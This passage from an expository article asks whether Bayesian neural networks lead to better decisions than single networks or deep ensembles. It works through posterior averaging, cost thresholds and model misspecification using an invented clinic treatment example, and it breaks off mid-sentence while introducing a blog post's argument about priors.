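# Do Bayesian Neural Networks Lead to Better Decisions? The Argument, the Evidence and How to Test It

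## Bayesian neural networks and the step from prediction to action

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which output the network computes from a given input. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights and keeps only that. Bayesian training keeps many settings that fit the data reasonably well and averages their predictions. When the settings give different answers for a new input, the averaged prediction is usually less confident than the individual ones.

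Advocates of the method expect this to help people who have to act on a prediction. In an invented example used throughout, a network estimates the probability of a disease from a patient's scan, and a clinic then decides whether to treat.

### From weights to a predictive distribution

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) describes a neural network as a probability model. Given an input *x* and weights *w*, the network assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) to each possible outcome *y*, which for the scan is "disease" or "no disease". The likelihood of a weight setting is the probability it gives to the outcomes recorded in the training data *D*, so weights that fit the data well have a high likelihood.

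Gradient descent maximises the likelihood by changing the weights in many small steps that each improve the fit. The result is one trained network, the *single network* of ordinary practice. Most practitioners also add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. It corresponds to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on zero, where a prior is a distribution over the weights that expresses which settings are plausible before any data come in. A single network trained with weight decay is therefore at a peak of the distribution that combines this prior with the data, and a Bayesian neural network also uses the rest of that distribution.

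People rarely have strong beliefs about the value of a single weight in a network with millions of them. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, points out that weights have no intuitive interpretation and that the Gaussian prior is popular because it is mathematically convenient. He also sees no strong evidence that the Gaussian prior does particular harm.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the rule with an infection test that is right 80% of the time, in a population where one person in a thousand has the infection. Someone who tests positive is either infected and correctly flagged (0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008) or healthy and wrongly flagged (0.2 × 0.999 = 0.1998). The probability of infection after a positive test is therefore 0.0008 / 0.2006, or about 0.4%. For a network, the hypothesis is a setting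 of the weights and the evidence is the training set:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. The denominator *p*(*D*) is the likelihood averaged over every weight setting that the prior allows. This average is easy to compute for two hypotheses, but nobody can compute it exactly for millions of weights, so practical Bayesian neural networks use approximations.

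To predict the outcome for a new input, the method averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The right-hand side replaces the integral with an average over *S* networks whose weights are drawn at random from the posterior. Each network counts equally because random draws already pick probable weights more often. Suppose that, for the patient's scan, five sampled networks predict disease probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.35. Their average, 0.12, is the estimate of the posterior predictive probability.

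Each sampled network must process the input separately. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling methods, estimates that prediction with a modern sampling-based network can require up to 1,000 times the computing resources of prediction with an ordinary one, even when the work runs in parallel.

### Four ways to approximate the posterior

**Variational inference** approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts that distribution to be as close to the posterior as possible. Blundell and colleagues made this work with standard training tools. At each step, their algorithm draws random noise, shifts and scales it to produce a sample of weights, and improves the shift and scale by gradient descent. The trained network has two numbers per weight, a mean and a spread.

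**Monte Carlo dropout** uses dropout, a common training method that sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left dropout on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the outputs. They showed mathematically that this amounts to approximate inference in a Bayesian model, so a network already trained with dropout can produce a predictive distribution without retraining.

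**The Laplace approximation** starts from a single trained network and fits a Gaussian around its weights. The curvature of the training loss sets the Gaussian's width, making it narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where the loss is flat. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) provides software that by default applies the method only to the network's last layer, which reduces the computation needed.

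**Stochastic-gradient sampling** adds a calibrated amount of random noise to each training step, so the weights keep moving instead of converging. With suitably small steps and enough time, they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and snapshots of the weights serve as samples. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate these methods as more faithful to the true posterior than variational inference, but computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings.

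The choice of approximation matters. The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, and Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the common variational methods and Monte Carlo dropout concentrate around one of them, which makes them understate uncertainty. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted the same small networks to 500 noisy points on a curve, using both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that uses the full dataset at every step. With 1,000 or more sigmoid units in the hidden layer, the variational predictions fell back to the prior, as if there had been no training data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo followed the curve much better, but its uncertainty bands were too narrow, and in wide networks they almost never contained the true value for inputs outside the training range.

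This was a toy problem with one input, so the size of these failures may not carry over to an image classifier. Still, a study that finds that "Bayesian" networks do or do not help has tested a particular approximation on a particular architecture, not the integral above.

### The non-Bayesian alternatives

The single network is the simplest neural baseline. It also outputs probabilities, so a clinic can act on them directly, and it needs one training run and one forward pass per prediction.

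The stronger rival is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed as an alternative to Bayesian networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights, then averages their predicted probabilities. The averaging formula is the same as for sampled networks, but each ensemble member comes from its own ordinary training run, whereas a Bayesian method tries to draw weights in proportion to the posterior. Researchers disagree about whether the ensemble is still a rough Bayesian method. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as a single network.

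Deep ensembles have been hard to beat on the standard benchmarks. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard, based mostly on comparisons from 2019 and 2020. Sommer and Rügamer think newer samplers have changed this. They report that sampling now takes about as much computation as the initial training, and they cite an image-classification test on a network with 11.2 million weights in which sampling reached 91% accuracy against 90% for a deep ensemble, with a somewhat better average log probability (−0.26 against −0.30). These comparisons measure the quality of predictions, not of the decisions people make with them.

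### Actions, losses and the cost threshold

An action is whatever the decision maker can choose, here to treat or not to treat. A loss function assigns a cost to each combination of action and true outcome. Suppose that needless treatment costs 1 unit, a missed case costs 9, and the right choice costs nothing:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 (false positive) |
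| Do not treat | 9 (false negative) | 0 |

The Bayes action is the one with the lowest expected loss under a given predictive distribution:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\,\ell(a, y)$$

Some authors use utility instead of loss. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), for example, defines the optimal decision as the one with the highest expected utility, which is the same as minimizing expected loss when loss is negative utility.

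With two actions the rule reduces to a threshold. Let *p* be the predicted probability of disease, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false positive and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative. Treatment goes wrong only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>. Withholding treatment goes wrong only if the patient is ill, so its expected loss is *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Treatment is the better choice when

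$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Costs of 1 and 9 give a threshold of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Equal costs would give 0.5, the cut-off that plain accuracy assumes. (If right choices also cost something, the rule survives with each cost read as the extra loss from choosing wrongly.)

The patient's posterior predictive probability of 0.12 is above the threshold. Treatment has an expected loss of 0.88 and no treatment 1.08, so the Bayes action is to treat. If a single network gives the same scan a probability of 0.05, the expected losses are 0.95 for treatment and 0.45 for no treatment, and a clinic that relies on that network doesn't treat the patient. Averaging over weights changes the action because two of the five plausible networks assign a much higher risk than the other three.

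A majority vote among the five networks would also have sent the patient home, since three of them give probabilities below 0.1. The Bayes action instead uses the averaged probability. Averaging each action's expected loss across the networks leads to the same choice, because expected loss is linear in the probabilities. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (2026) takes this second approach, recommending that ecologists compute the utility of each action under each posterior sample, average over the samples, and pick the action with the highest average.

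Five samples are far too few for this patient, though. The five probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their average has a standard error of about 0.06, and the true average could easily be 0.08 rather than 0.12. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take nearly 190 networks. A patient whose average is 0.7 needs far fewer, because no plausible error would bring it below 0.1. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) uses this observation in a stopping rule that draws networks for each input only until the required decision is statistically secure. In the experiments, the rule used fewer draws on easy inputs and kept the decisions reliable.

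### Ignorance and noise

For one further patient, every sampled network gives a disease probability of 0.5. For another, half of the networks give 0.05 and the other half give 0.95. The posterior predictive probability is 0.5 for both patients because it averages over the networks, which leaves out how much they disagree.

The first patient's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the data. About half of scans like this one come from ill people, and the image does not contain the information needed to tell whether this patient is ill. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly. The second patient's uncertainty is epistemic. The training data do not determine which networks are right about such scans, perhaps because the training set had few similar ones, and more data could resolve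 this. The most-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty, from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

Researchers distinguish the two because they call for different responses. Collecting more scans of the same kind may resolve the second case but won't help with the first. The distinction is also the main argument for Bayesian networks over single ones. A single network can represent noise by outputting 0.5, but it has only one setting of the weights, so it can't give a spread of answers that would show what it has not learned. Gal and Ghahramani describe how such a network can extrapolate to a probability of nearly 1 for one class when an input is far from its training data, while an average over the plausible networks stays more moderate.

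The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Adding a blood test to the scan might resolve the first patient's case, so noise that seemed irreducible would become reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of further data from the same source, yet disappears with one sample from a different source. Gillis and Trappenberg regard the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. The safest reading of "epistemic" is the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove, though the data may have to come from a new source.

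For a one-off choice between treating and not treating, the two patients with an averaged probability of 0.5 get the same action, because the expected loss depends only on that average. Epistemic uncertainty can affect this choice only by changing the average, as it did for the patient at 0.12. When the clinic has other options, such as ordering a test, epistemic uncertainty can change the best action even if the average stays the same.

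### Better actions than what?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) urges researchers to judge new methods by their practical utility in decisions, ahead of measures of how well they approximate the posterior. For Bayesian neural networks, this means testing whether the clinic, given the same patients and costs, does better by acting on the averaged distribution than on the output of a single network or a deep ensemble. The measure is realised utility, which is the payoff or avoided cost of the actions taken, scored on the true outcomes.

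The Bayes action is optimal only under the distribution used to compute it, so choosing it does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose the Bayesian network gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.12 probability of illness, which leads the clinic to treat them all, and the single network gives 0.05, which leads it to treat none. If 120 patients are ill, treating everyone gives a loss of 880 units and treating no one gives a loss of 1,080, so the Bayesian network reduces the loss by 200. If only 50 are ill, the losses are 950 and 450, so the Bayesian network's more cautious probabilities increase the loss by 500.

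## A predictive distribution has value only where it changes an action

In the last example, one network gave all 1,000 patients a 0.12 probability of illness and the other gave them 0.05. The clinic's losses differed only because the treatment threshold of 0.1 lies between those numbers. If the single network had given 0.11, the clinic would have treated the same people and had the same losses.

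The general argument has two premises:

1. Utility depends on the action that someone takes and on the true outcome. The clinic's table of losses has a row for each action and a column for each outcome, and nothing in it refers to the probability that led to the action.
2. A prediction affects utility only through the action that someone chooses. The patient is ill or healthy whatever the network outputs.

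It follows that two models that lead to the same action on every input have the same realised utility, however different their probabilities are. For *n* patients, the difference in average loss between models *A* and *B* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(a_i^{A},y_i)-\ell(a_i^{B},y_i)\Big]$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> is the action that the clinic takes for patient *i* when it relies on model *A*. A patient who gets the same action either way adds zero to the sum, so the whole difference comes from the patients whose action changes.

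The second premise still holds when people react to a forecast, because their reactions belong on the list of actions. For example, a patient who hears that she has a 35% risk may stop smoking, and the forecast then changes her outcome through that action.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a weather forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement from its quality (how well it matches what happens) and its value (how much decision makers benefit from using it). A model's forecasts can improve in quality without gaining any value.

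### The treatment example

Suppose two models give a patient disease probabilities of 0.02 and 0.06. The second is three times the first, but both are below the treatment threshold of 0.1, so the clinic doesn't treat in either case and the two forecasts have the same value. Now suppose the models give 0.08 and 0.13. The difference is about the same size, but the threshold lies between the two forecasts, so the clinic treats only if it relies on the second model. If the patient's true probability is 0.12, treating has an expected loss of 0.88 and not treating 1.08, so relying on the second model reduces the expected loss by 0.20.

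The gain has a simple formula. At a true probability *q*, the expected losses of the two actions differ by

$$\big|\,q\,C_{FN}-(1-q)\,C_{FP}\,\big| = (C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,|q-t|$$

where *t* is the threshold. With the clinic's costs this is 10 × |*q* − 0.1|. The stakes therefore depend on how far the *true* probability is from the threshold, and the distance between the two forecasts does not matter. If the patient's true probability were 0.5, moving the forecast from 0.08 to 0.13 would gain 4.00. If it were 0.09, the same move would lose 0.10, because the clinic would treat someone whom it should have sent home.

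A forecast can also be very inaccurate and do no harm. A model that predicts a risk of 0.99 for the patient whose true risk is 0.12 leads to the same treatment as one that predicts 0.12.

The average gain over all patients can be small even when the gain for an affected patient is not. If the two models lead to different actions for 3 patients in 100, and each of those changes gains 0.20 units, the average gain is 0.006 units per patient.

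*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) proves a theorem with the same structure. It concerns screening for osteoarthritis, where a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm and the best threshold is therefore 1/3. For a decision tree that sorts patients into groups by risk, the theorem gives the long-run reduction in loss from using that threshold instead of 0.5. Only groups with a true risk between 1/3 and 1/2 appear in the formula, because everyone else gets the same action under both thresholds.

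### Why the spread drops out of a one-off decision

The clinic's Bayesian network offers more than an average, since it also shows how far the sampled networks disagree. For a one-off choice under expected utility, that extra information is irrelevant, and the proof takes one line. Under a single weight setting *w*, the expected loss of action *a* is the sum over outcomes of *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) ℓ(*a*, *y*). Averaging this over the posterior gives

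$$\int \Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)\,\ell(a,y)\Big]\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;=\; \sum_y \ell(a,y)\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw \;=\; \sum_y \ell(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,D)$$

The loss ℓ(*a*, *y*) moves outside the integral because it does not depend on the weights. The remaining integral is the posterior predictive probability, so two posteriors with the same predictive distribution give every action the same expected loss.

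The five networks from the earlier example gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.35. Their expected losses for treating the patient are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.86 and 0.65, which average 0.88. Their expected losses for not treating are 0.18, 0.36, 0.45, 1.26 and 3.15, which average 1.08. Five networks that all gave 0.12, or one ordinary network that gave 0.12, would produce the same two values. A Bayesian network can therefore lead to a better decision than a single network here only if its average probability is better.

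Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, reaches the same result for what he calls a risk-neutral agent, one that maximises average utility. Such an agent needs no information about the weights beyond the posterior predictive distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that Bayesians often use this argument against separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent that has to decide now. They add that an agent can often refuse, wait or collect more data. The proof does not cover those cases, or a decision maker who dislikes disagreement between models for its own sake.

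The probability to average is that of the outcome the loss depends on, which may involve several events at once. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (Self and Cheeseman, 2013; first presented in 1987) gives the example of a manufacturer who sells pins in boxes of 100 and guarantees that no box has more than 10 defective ones. If exactly 6% of pins are defective, 3.8% of boxes break the guarantee. If the 6% is an estimate from a sample of only 100 pins, the true rate could be higher or lower, and averaging over the possible rates raises the figure to 9.9%.

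The chance that the next single pin is defective is 6% in both cases. But all the pins in a box share the same unknown rate, so a high rate affects the whole box. Suppose checking a box costs 1 unit and a broken guarantee costs 20. The manufacturer should then check every box if more than 5% of boxes would break the guarantee, and the two calculations lead to opposite actions. This is consistent with the proof because the relevant outcome *y* is the number of defects in a box, and uncertainty about the rate has already widened its predictive distribution.

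### Uncertainty as the loss of the best action

If probabilities matter only through actions, it makes sense to measure uncertainty in the same way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* does this, building on work that Morris DeGroot published in 1962. It defines the uncertainty of a predictive distribution *p* as the expected loss that remains after the decision maker has chosen the best action under *p*:

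$$h[p] = \min_a \sum_y p(y)\,\ell(a,y)$$

For the clinic, *h* is the smaller of 1 − *p* (the expected loss of treating) and 9*p* (the expected loss of not treating). The table compares *h* with two common general-purpose measures, variance and entropy (in natural-log units).

| Probability of disease | Best action | Clinic's uncertainty *h* | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do not treat | 0.45 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
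| 0.10 | Either | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | Treat | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | Treat | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Variance and entropy are highest at a probability of 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess, but the clinic's uncertainty is highest at 0.1, where the choice between treating and not treating is closest. Each also has the same value at 0.1 and 0.9, although a patient at 0.1 has nine times the expected loss of a patient at 0.9.

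Variance and entropy are themselves special cases of *h* for particular decisions. Suppose the action is to state a number *a*, and the loss is the squared error (*a* − *y*)². The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-y)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \big(a-\mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2$$

Only the second part depends on *a*, and it is zero when *a* is the mean. The best action is therefore to report the mean, and the remaining loss is the variance.

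Now suppose that the action is to state a whole distribution *q*, with a loss of −log *q*(*y*), so that giving a low probability to what actually happens is expensive. This is the log loss, and its expected value also splits:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of *p*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p* and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best action is to state *p* itself, which leaves a loss equal to the entropy. Someone who reports entropy as "the" uncertainty has therefore chosen a loss function, perhaps without meaning to.

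We can measure how bad a wrong forecast is in the same way, by the extra expected loss from acting on it when the outcomes follow a different distribution. For the clinic, this extra loss is zero if the forecast and the true probability *q* are on the same side of 0.1, and 10 × |*q* − 0.1| otherwise.

For the patient whose true probability is 0.12, a forecast of 0.08 is nearly perfect under log loss (an extra loss of 0.01) and a forecast of 0.99 is very poor (3.69). But the forecast of 0.08 adds 0.20 to the clinic's loss, while the forecast of 0.99 adds nothing. Each ranking is right for a different decision, and a clinic that picked its model by log loss on patients like this one would pick the wrong model.

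### How much do plausible networks disagree?

Averaging over weights can change an action only if the plausible networks lead to different actions. If one action has the lowest expected loss under every sampled network, it also has the lowest expected loss under their averaged prediction. The share of cases in which the networks lead to different actions is therefore an upper limit on how often averaging can change the action chosen using any single network.

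Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) made an early study of such disagreement in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*. They trained 200 networks on MIMIC-III, a public dataset of 46,520 intensive-care patients at one hospital, to predict which patients would die there. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

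The 200 networks scored almost the same on the usual measures. Their area under the ROC curve, the chance that a network assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, averaged 0.862 on the test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The networks were also well calibrated. Yet for some patients, their highest and lowest predicted probabilities of death differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

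The disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network the threshold at which it caught 70% of deaths with as few false alarms as possible. Of the two patients they show as examples, the networks agreed on the decision for one and were sharply divided on the other.

The 57.5-point figure needs care because it is the full range across 200 networks for the most extreme patients, and adding networks can widen that range but never narrow it. Each network also had its own threshold, which accounts for some of the split decisions. More importantly, the experiments compared the networks' predictions and decisions with one another and did not measure whether acting on the average would have led to a lower loss.

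The Bayesian networks in the study did about as well as the ensemble of 200. The most successful design on this dataset used a distribution only over the embeddings, the weights that turn medical codes and words into numbers. Its area under the curve was 0.861, against 0.864 for the ensemble, and its predictions for four example patients had a similar spread. It needed 7.2 million parameters, while the ensemble needed 6.2 million for each of its 200 members. The Bayesian network therefore takes much less computation, but these results give no reason to expect it to change treatment decisions.

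Dusenberry and colleagues also argue that hiding the spread from a physician is probably harmful, because the average alone does not show whether the model is unsure. The linearity proof implies that hiding it does harm only if the physician can do something other than act immediately on the forecast, or would misuse the forecast without seeing the spread.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. With two exceptions, no network's accuracy differed significantly from that of the best one in its group.

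The share of images on which the networks disagreed about the diagnosis ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, with one architecture) to 50% (breast ultrasound, with another). Averaging those 50 networks could therefore change the diagnosis on at most 1.2% of the blood cell images, but it could change far more of the breast ultrasound diagnoses. These figures are based on the most probable diagnosis, which is the right basis for action only when all errors are equally harmful. If a clinic acted at a probability threshold of 0.1, the networks would disagree about what to do on a different set of images.

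Disagreement also tended to shrink as accuracy rose. On OCT scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. Outside medicine, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a reoffending prediction tool that had been in use for over 15 years. Many models with different coefficients were about equally accurate, but they did not necessarily disagree severely about individual inmates. Averaging may therefore change very little, and its potential effect has to be checked for each application.

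### Objections to the argument

Forecasters often don't know who will use their forecasts. Self and Cheeseman give the example of a scientist who measures the strength of a type of steel without knowing what anyone will build from it. They recommend publishing a full probability distribution, so that any later user can add a utility function and find the best action. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) also supports this. The most probable category often fails to minimise expected loss, so a published label such as "healthy" can be useless to someone for whom some errors are worse than others.

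A forecast may have later users with different decision thresholds, which is a good reason to publish probabilities. This is compatible with the argument, because those users still benefit only through what they do. Forecasts of 0.08 and 0.13 differ in value only for users whose thresholds lie between those numbers. A comparison between models therefore has to cover several possible users.

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, face this problem when choosing which data to collect for other people. They either average the loss over the rules those people might follow or minimise the worst-case loss. Forecasts can be compared in the same way. If three quarters of users have the clinic's costs and the rest have a threshold of 0.5, the better forecast for the patient at 0.12 gains 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 on average.

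Iqbal and Rainforth also show that more information can hurt when the user follows a fixed rule. Suppose a hospital has the same costs as the clinic but treats only when the probability is 0.5 or higher. It treats a patient with a probability of 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.5. A further test would move the probability to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chance. At 0.6 the hospital still treats, with an expected loss of 0.4, but at 0.4 it sends the patient home, with an expected loss of 3.6. The average is 2.0, four times the loss without the test. A clinic with the correct threshold would treat in both cases and lose nothing by testing, apart from the cost of the test.

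A distribution can also be reliable for one user and misleading for another. Say that half of the clinic's patients are young, with a true risk of 5%, and half are old, with a true risk of 19%. A network that ignores age predicts a 12% risk for everyone. With the original costs, this forecast implies an average loss of 1.08 per patient if the clinic treats no one, which is correct. If a missed case costs 18 in an old patient, the forecast implies an average loss of 1.62, but the true average is 1.94. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) builds a theory around this distinction. A distribution is "safe" for a task if predictions based on it turn out as good as they would be if it were true, and the same distribution can be safe for one loss function and unsafe for another.

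Estimating a forecast's value therefore requires knowing its users. Doswell and Brooks conclude in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that the relationship between accuracy and value is too complicated to determine from theory, and that forecasters who want credible estimates of value must work more closely with the people they serve.

Another objection is that people respond to a stated uncertainty. A doctor who reads "12%, with models ranging from 2% to 35%" may act differently from one who reads "12%". If so, the value of showing the range is the resulting reduction in expected loss, which can be negative. For example, a doctor who distrusts the forecast because of the wide range and sends the patient home raises the expected loss from 0.88 to 1.08.

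*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) proposes a way to calculate the most a display could improve decisions. It compares an ideal decision maker who sees the displayed information with one who knows only the overall frequencies and must choose one fixed action. For the young and old patients, the best fixed action is to treat everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.88. An ideal doctor who sees separate forecasts treats only the old patients, which lowers the average loss to 0.63. The display can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.25 per patient, and real doctors may benefit less.

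Observing without predicting can lead to a worse decision than not observing at all. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2023) describes a driver who sees a truck in the next lane braking and moves into the gap, without considering that the truck may be braking for a hidden car that is cutting in. A driver who had not noticed the truck braking would have stayed in lane and been safer. In Xu's terms, the observation alone has negative value here, but adding the correct prediction to an observation never does.

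The LessWrong post *Why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that the benefit of forecasts comes in meetings, when two people discover that their forecasts are 40% apart, and that small gains in accuracy matter little there. That may well be right, but the benefit still comes through actions, since the two people then go over their reasons, look for evidence or choose a different plan.

Finally, people make some forecasts to understand something, without intending to act on them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* can accommodate these because it counts reporting a distribution as an action, with log loss as one possible loss function. But when the report is the action, any change in the probabilities is a change of action, so forecasts of 0.02 and 0.06 no longer have the same value. If the patient's true probability is 0.06, reporting 0.06 instead of 0.02 improves the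 expected log loss by about 0.03. The clinic's own expected loss is 0.54 with either forecast, because it sends the patient home both times.

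## Why averaging over weights should help, and where the guarantee stops

A Bayesian network and a single network sometimes put a patient on opposite sides of the clinic's treatment threshold. The main theoretical reason to follow the Bayesian network is a theorem of decision theory that acting on the exact posterior predictive distribution gives the lowest possible expected loss, averaged over the prior, for any loss function.

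### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that data arise as follows:

1. A random draw from the prior *p*(*w*) fixes the true weights *w*.
2. The network with these weights generates the training data *D*, with probability *p*(*D* | *w*).
3. The same network generates the outcome *y* for a new input *x*, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*).

The decision maker sees *D* and *x* but not *w*, and uses some rule δ to turn them into an action. The rule can be anything, such as acting on a single network trained on *D*, on a deep ensemble or on a doctor's judgement. Its average loss is

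$$R(\delta)=\int p(w)\sum_D p(D\mid w)\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)\,\ell(\delta(D,x),y)\,dw$$

By Bayes' rule, *p*(*w*)*p*(*D* | *w*) equals *p*(*D*)*p*(*w* | *D*). Substituting this and carrying out the integral over the weights gives

$$R(\delta)=\sum_D p(D)\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x,D)\,\ell(\delta(D,x),y)\Big]$$

The bracket is the expected loss of the chosen action under the posterior predictive distribution. A rule can choose a separate action for each possible dataset, so minimising each bracket minimises the whole sum. The Bayes action minimises each bracket by definition, so no other rule can have a lower average loss.

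The proof works for any loss function, so the same predictive distribution is optimal for decision makers with quite different costs.

Averaging over weights can change a decision. Suppose only two weight settings are still plausible after training. Network A predicts a 2% risk for a patient and has a posterior probability of 0.7, and network B predicts a 35% risk and has a posterior probability of 0.3. The averaged risk is about 12%, so the clinic treats the patient, which it would not do if it relied only on network A, the more probable one.

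| True network | Posterior probability | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 1.07 |

Treating is worse by 0.80 units in 70% of such cases and better by 2.50 in the other 30%, so the clinic gains 0.19 units on average by following the averaged forecast.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used the theorem to check a sampling method in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They drew the weights of small networks from the prior and generated artificial data with those networks. Under these conditions the ordinary posterior must give the best predictions on average, and it did in their test.

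Real data do not come from a known prior. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, documents a November 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl where researchers in Bayesian deep learning discussed what this means for the theorem. Alexander Alemi noted there that Bayesian predictions are provably optimal "only in expectation and if well-specified". Jeremias Knoblauch listed three assumptions of traditional Bayesian inference: the model is well specified, the prior captures real beliefs, and the computation is feasible. The theorem also assumes that the average over the prior is the right thing to minimise.

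### When no weight setting is correct

A model is misspecified if none of its weight settings gives the true probabilities. More data can then make decisions worse.

Suppose a model allows only two risks for a group of patients, 5% and 25%, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The true risk is 12%. Before seeing any data, the clinic averages the two to 15% and treats, which is the right choice. After 500 patients, 60 of whom were ill, the odds are about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the 5% risk, because it fits the data slightly better. The averaged forecast is now 5%, so the clinic treats nobody, and its expected loss rises by 0.20 per patient.

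A fixed mixture of the two possibilities, weighted 65 to 35, would give exactly 12%. But *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) explains that Bayesian averaging assumes one hypothesis is correct and spreads its weight only because the data don't yet identify which. With enough data, it settles on one. Wilson considers this desirable in many cases, because modern networks are so flexible that some weight setting probably describes the truth well.

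Flexible networks can still have the wrong likelihood, for example because it assumes the wrong kind of noise. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) examined deep Q-learning, in which a network learns by trial and error how much future reward each action will bring. Bayesian versions usually assume Gaussian prediction errors. Statistical tests on 19 simulated environments showed that the errors were often not Gaussian, and the logistic distribution that some researchers prefer was not correct either. With a wrong likelihood, the posterior can narrow at the wrong speed and around the wrong weights, however much data the learner collects.

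Wenzel and colleagues cite proofs that, for several simpler statistical models, the averaged prediction can beat the single best fit even when the model is misspecified. Nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. Some researchers therefore modify Bayes' rule, for example by giving the likelihood less weight, replacing it with a measure of fit less sensitive to outliers, or fitting the posterior to the loss of a known decision.

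### Does the prior express real beliefs?

In the example with networks A and B, the 30% probability of B depends partly on the prior. If the prior favours B too strongly and B is correct in only 10% of such cases, treating the patient raises the average loss by 0.47 instead of lowering it by 0.19. Treatment lowers the average loss only if B is correct in more than about 24% of such cases.

Gelada and Buckman, two machine-learning researchers, argued around the start of 2020 that nobody had shown that the usual priors for neural networks are any good. Their blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, has an argument that we can restate for the clinic:

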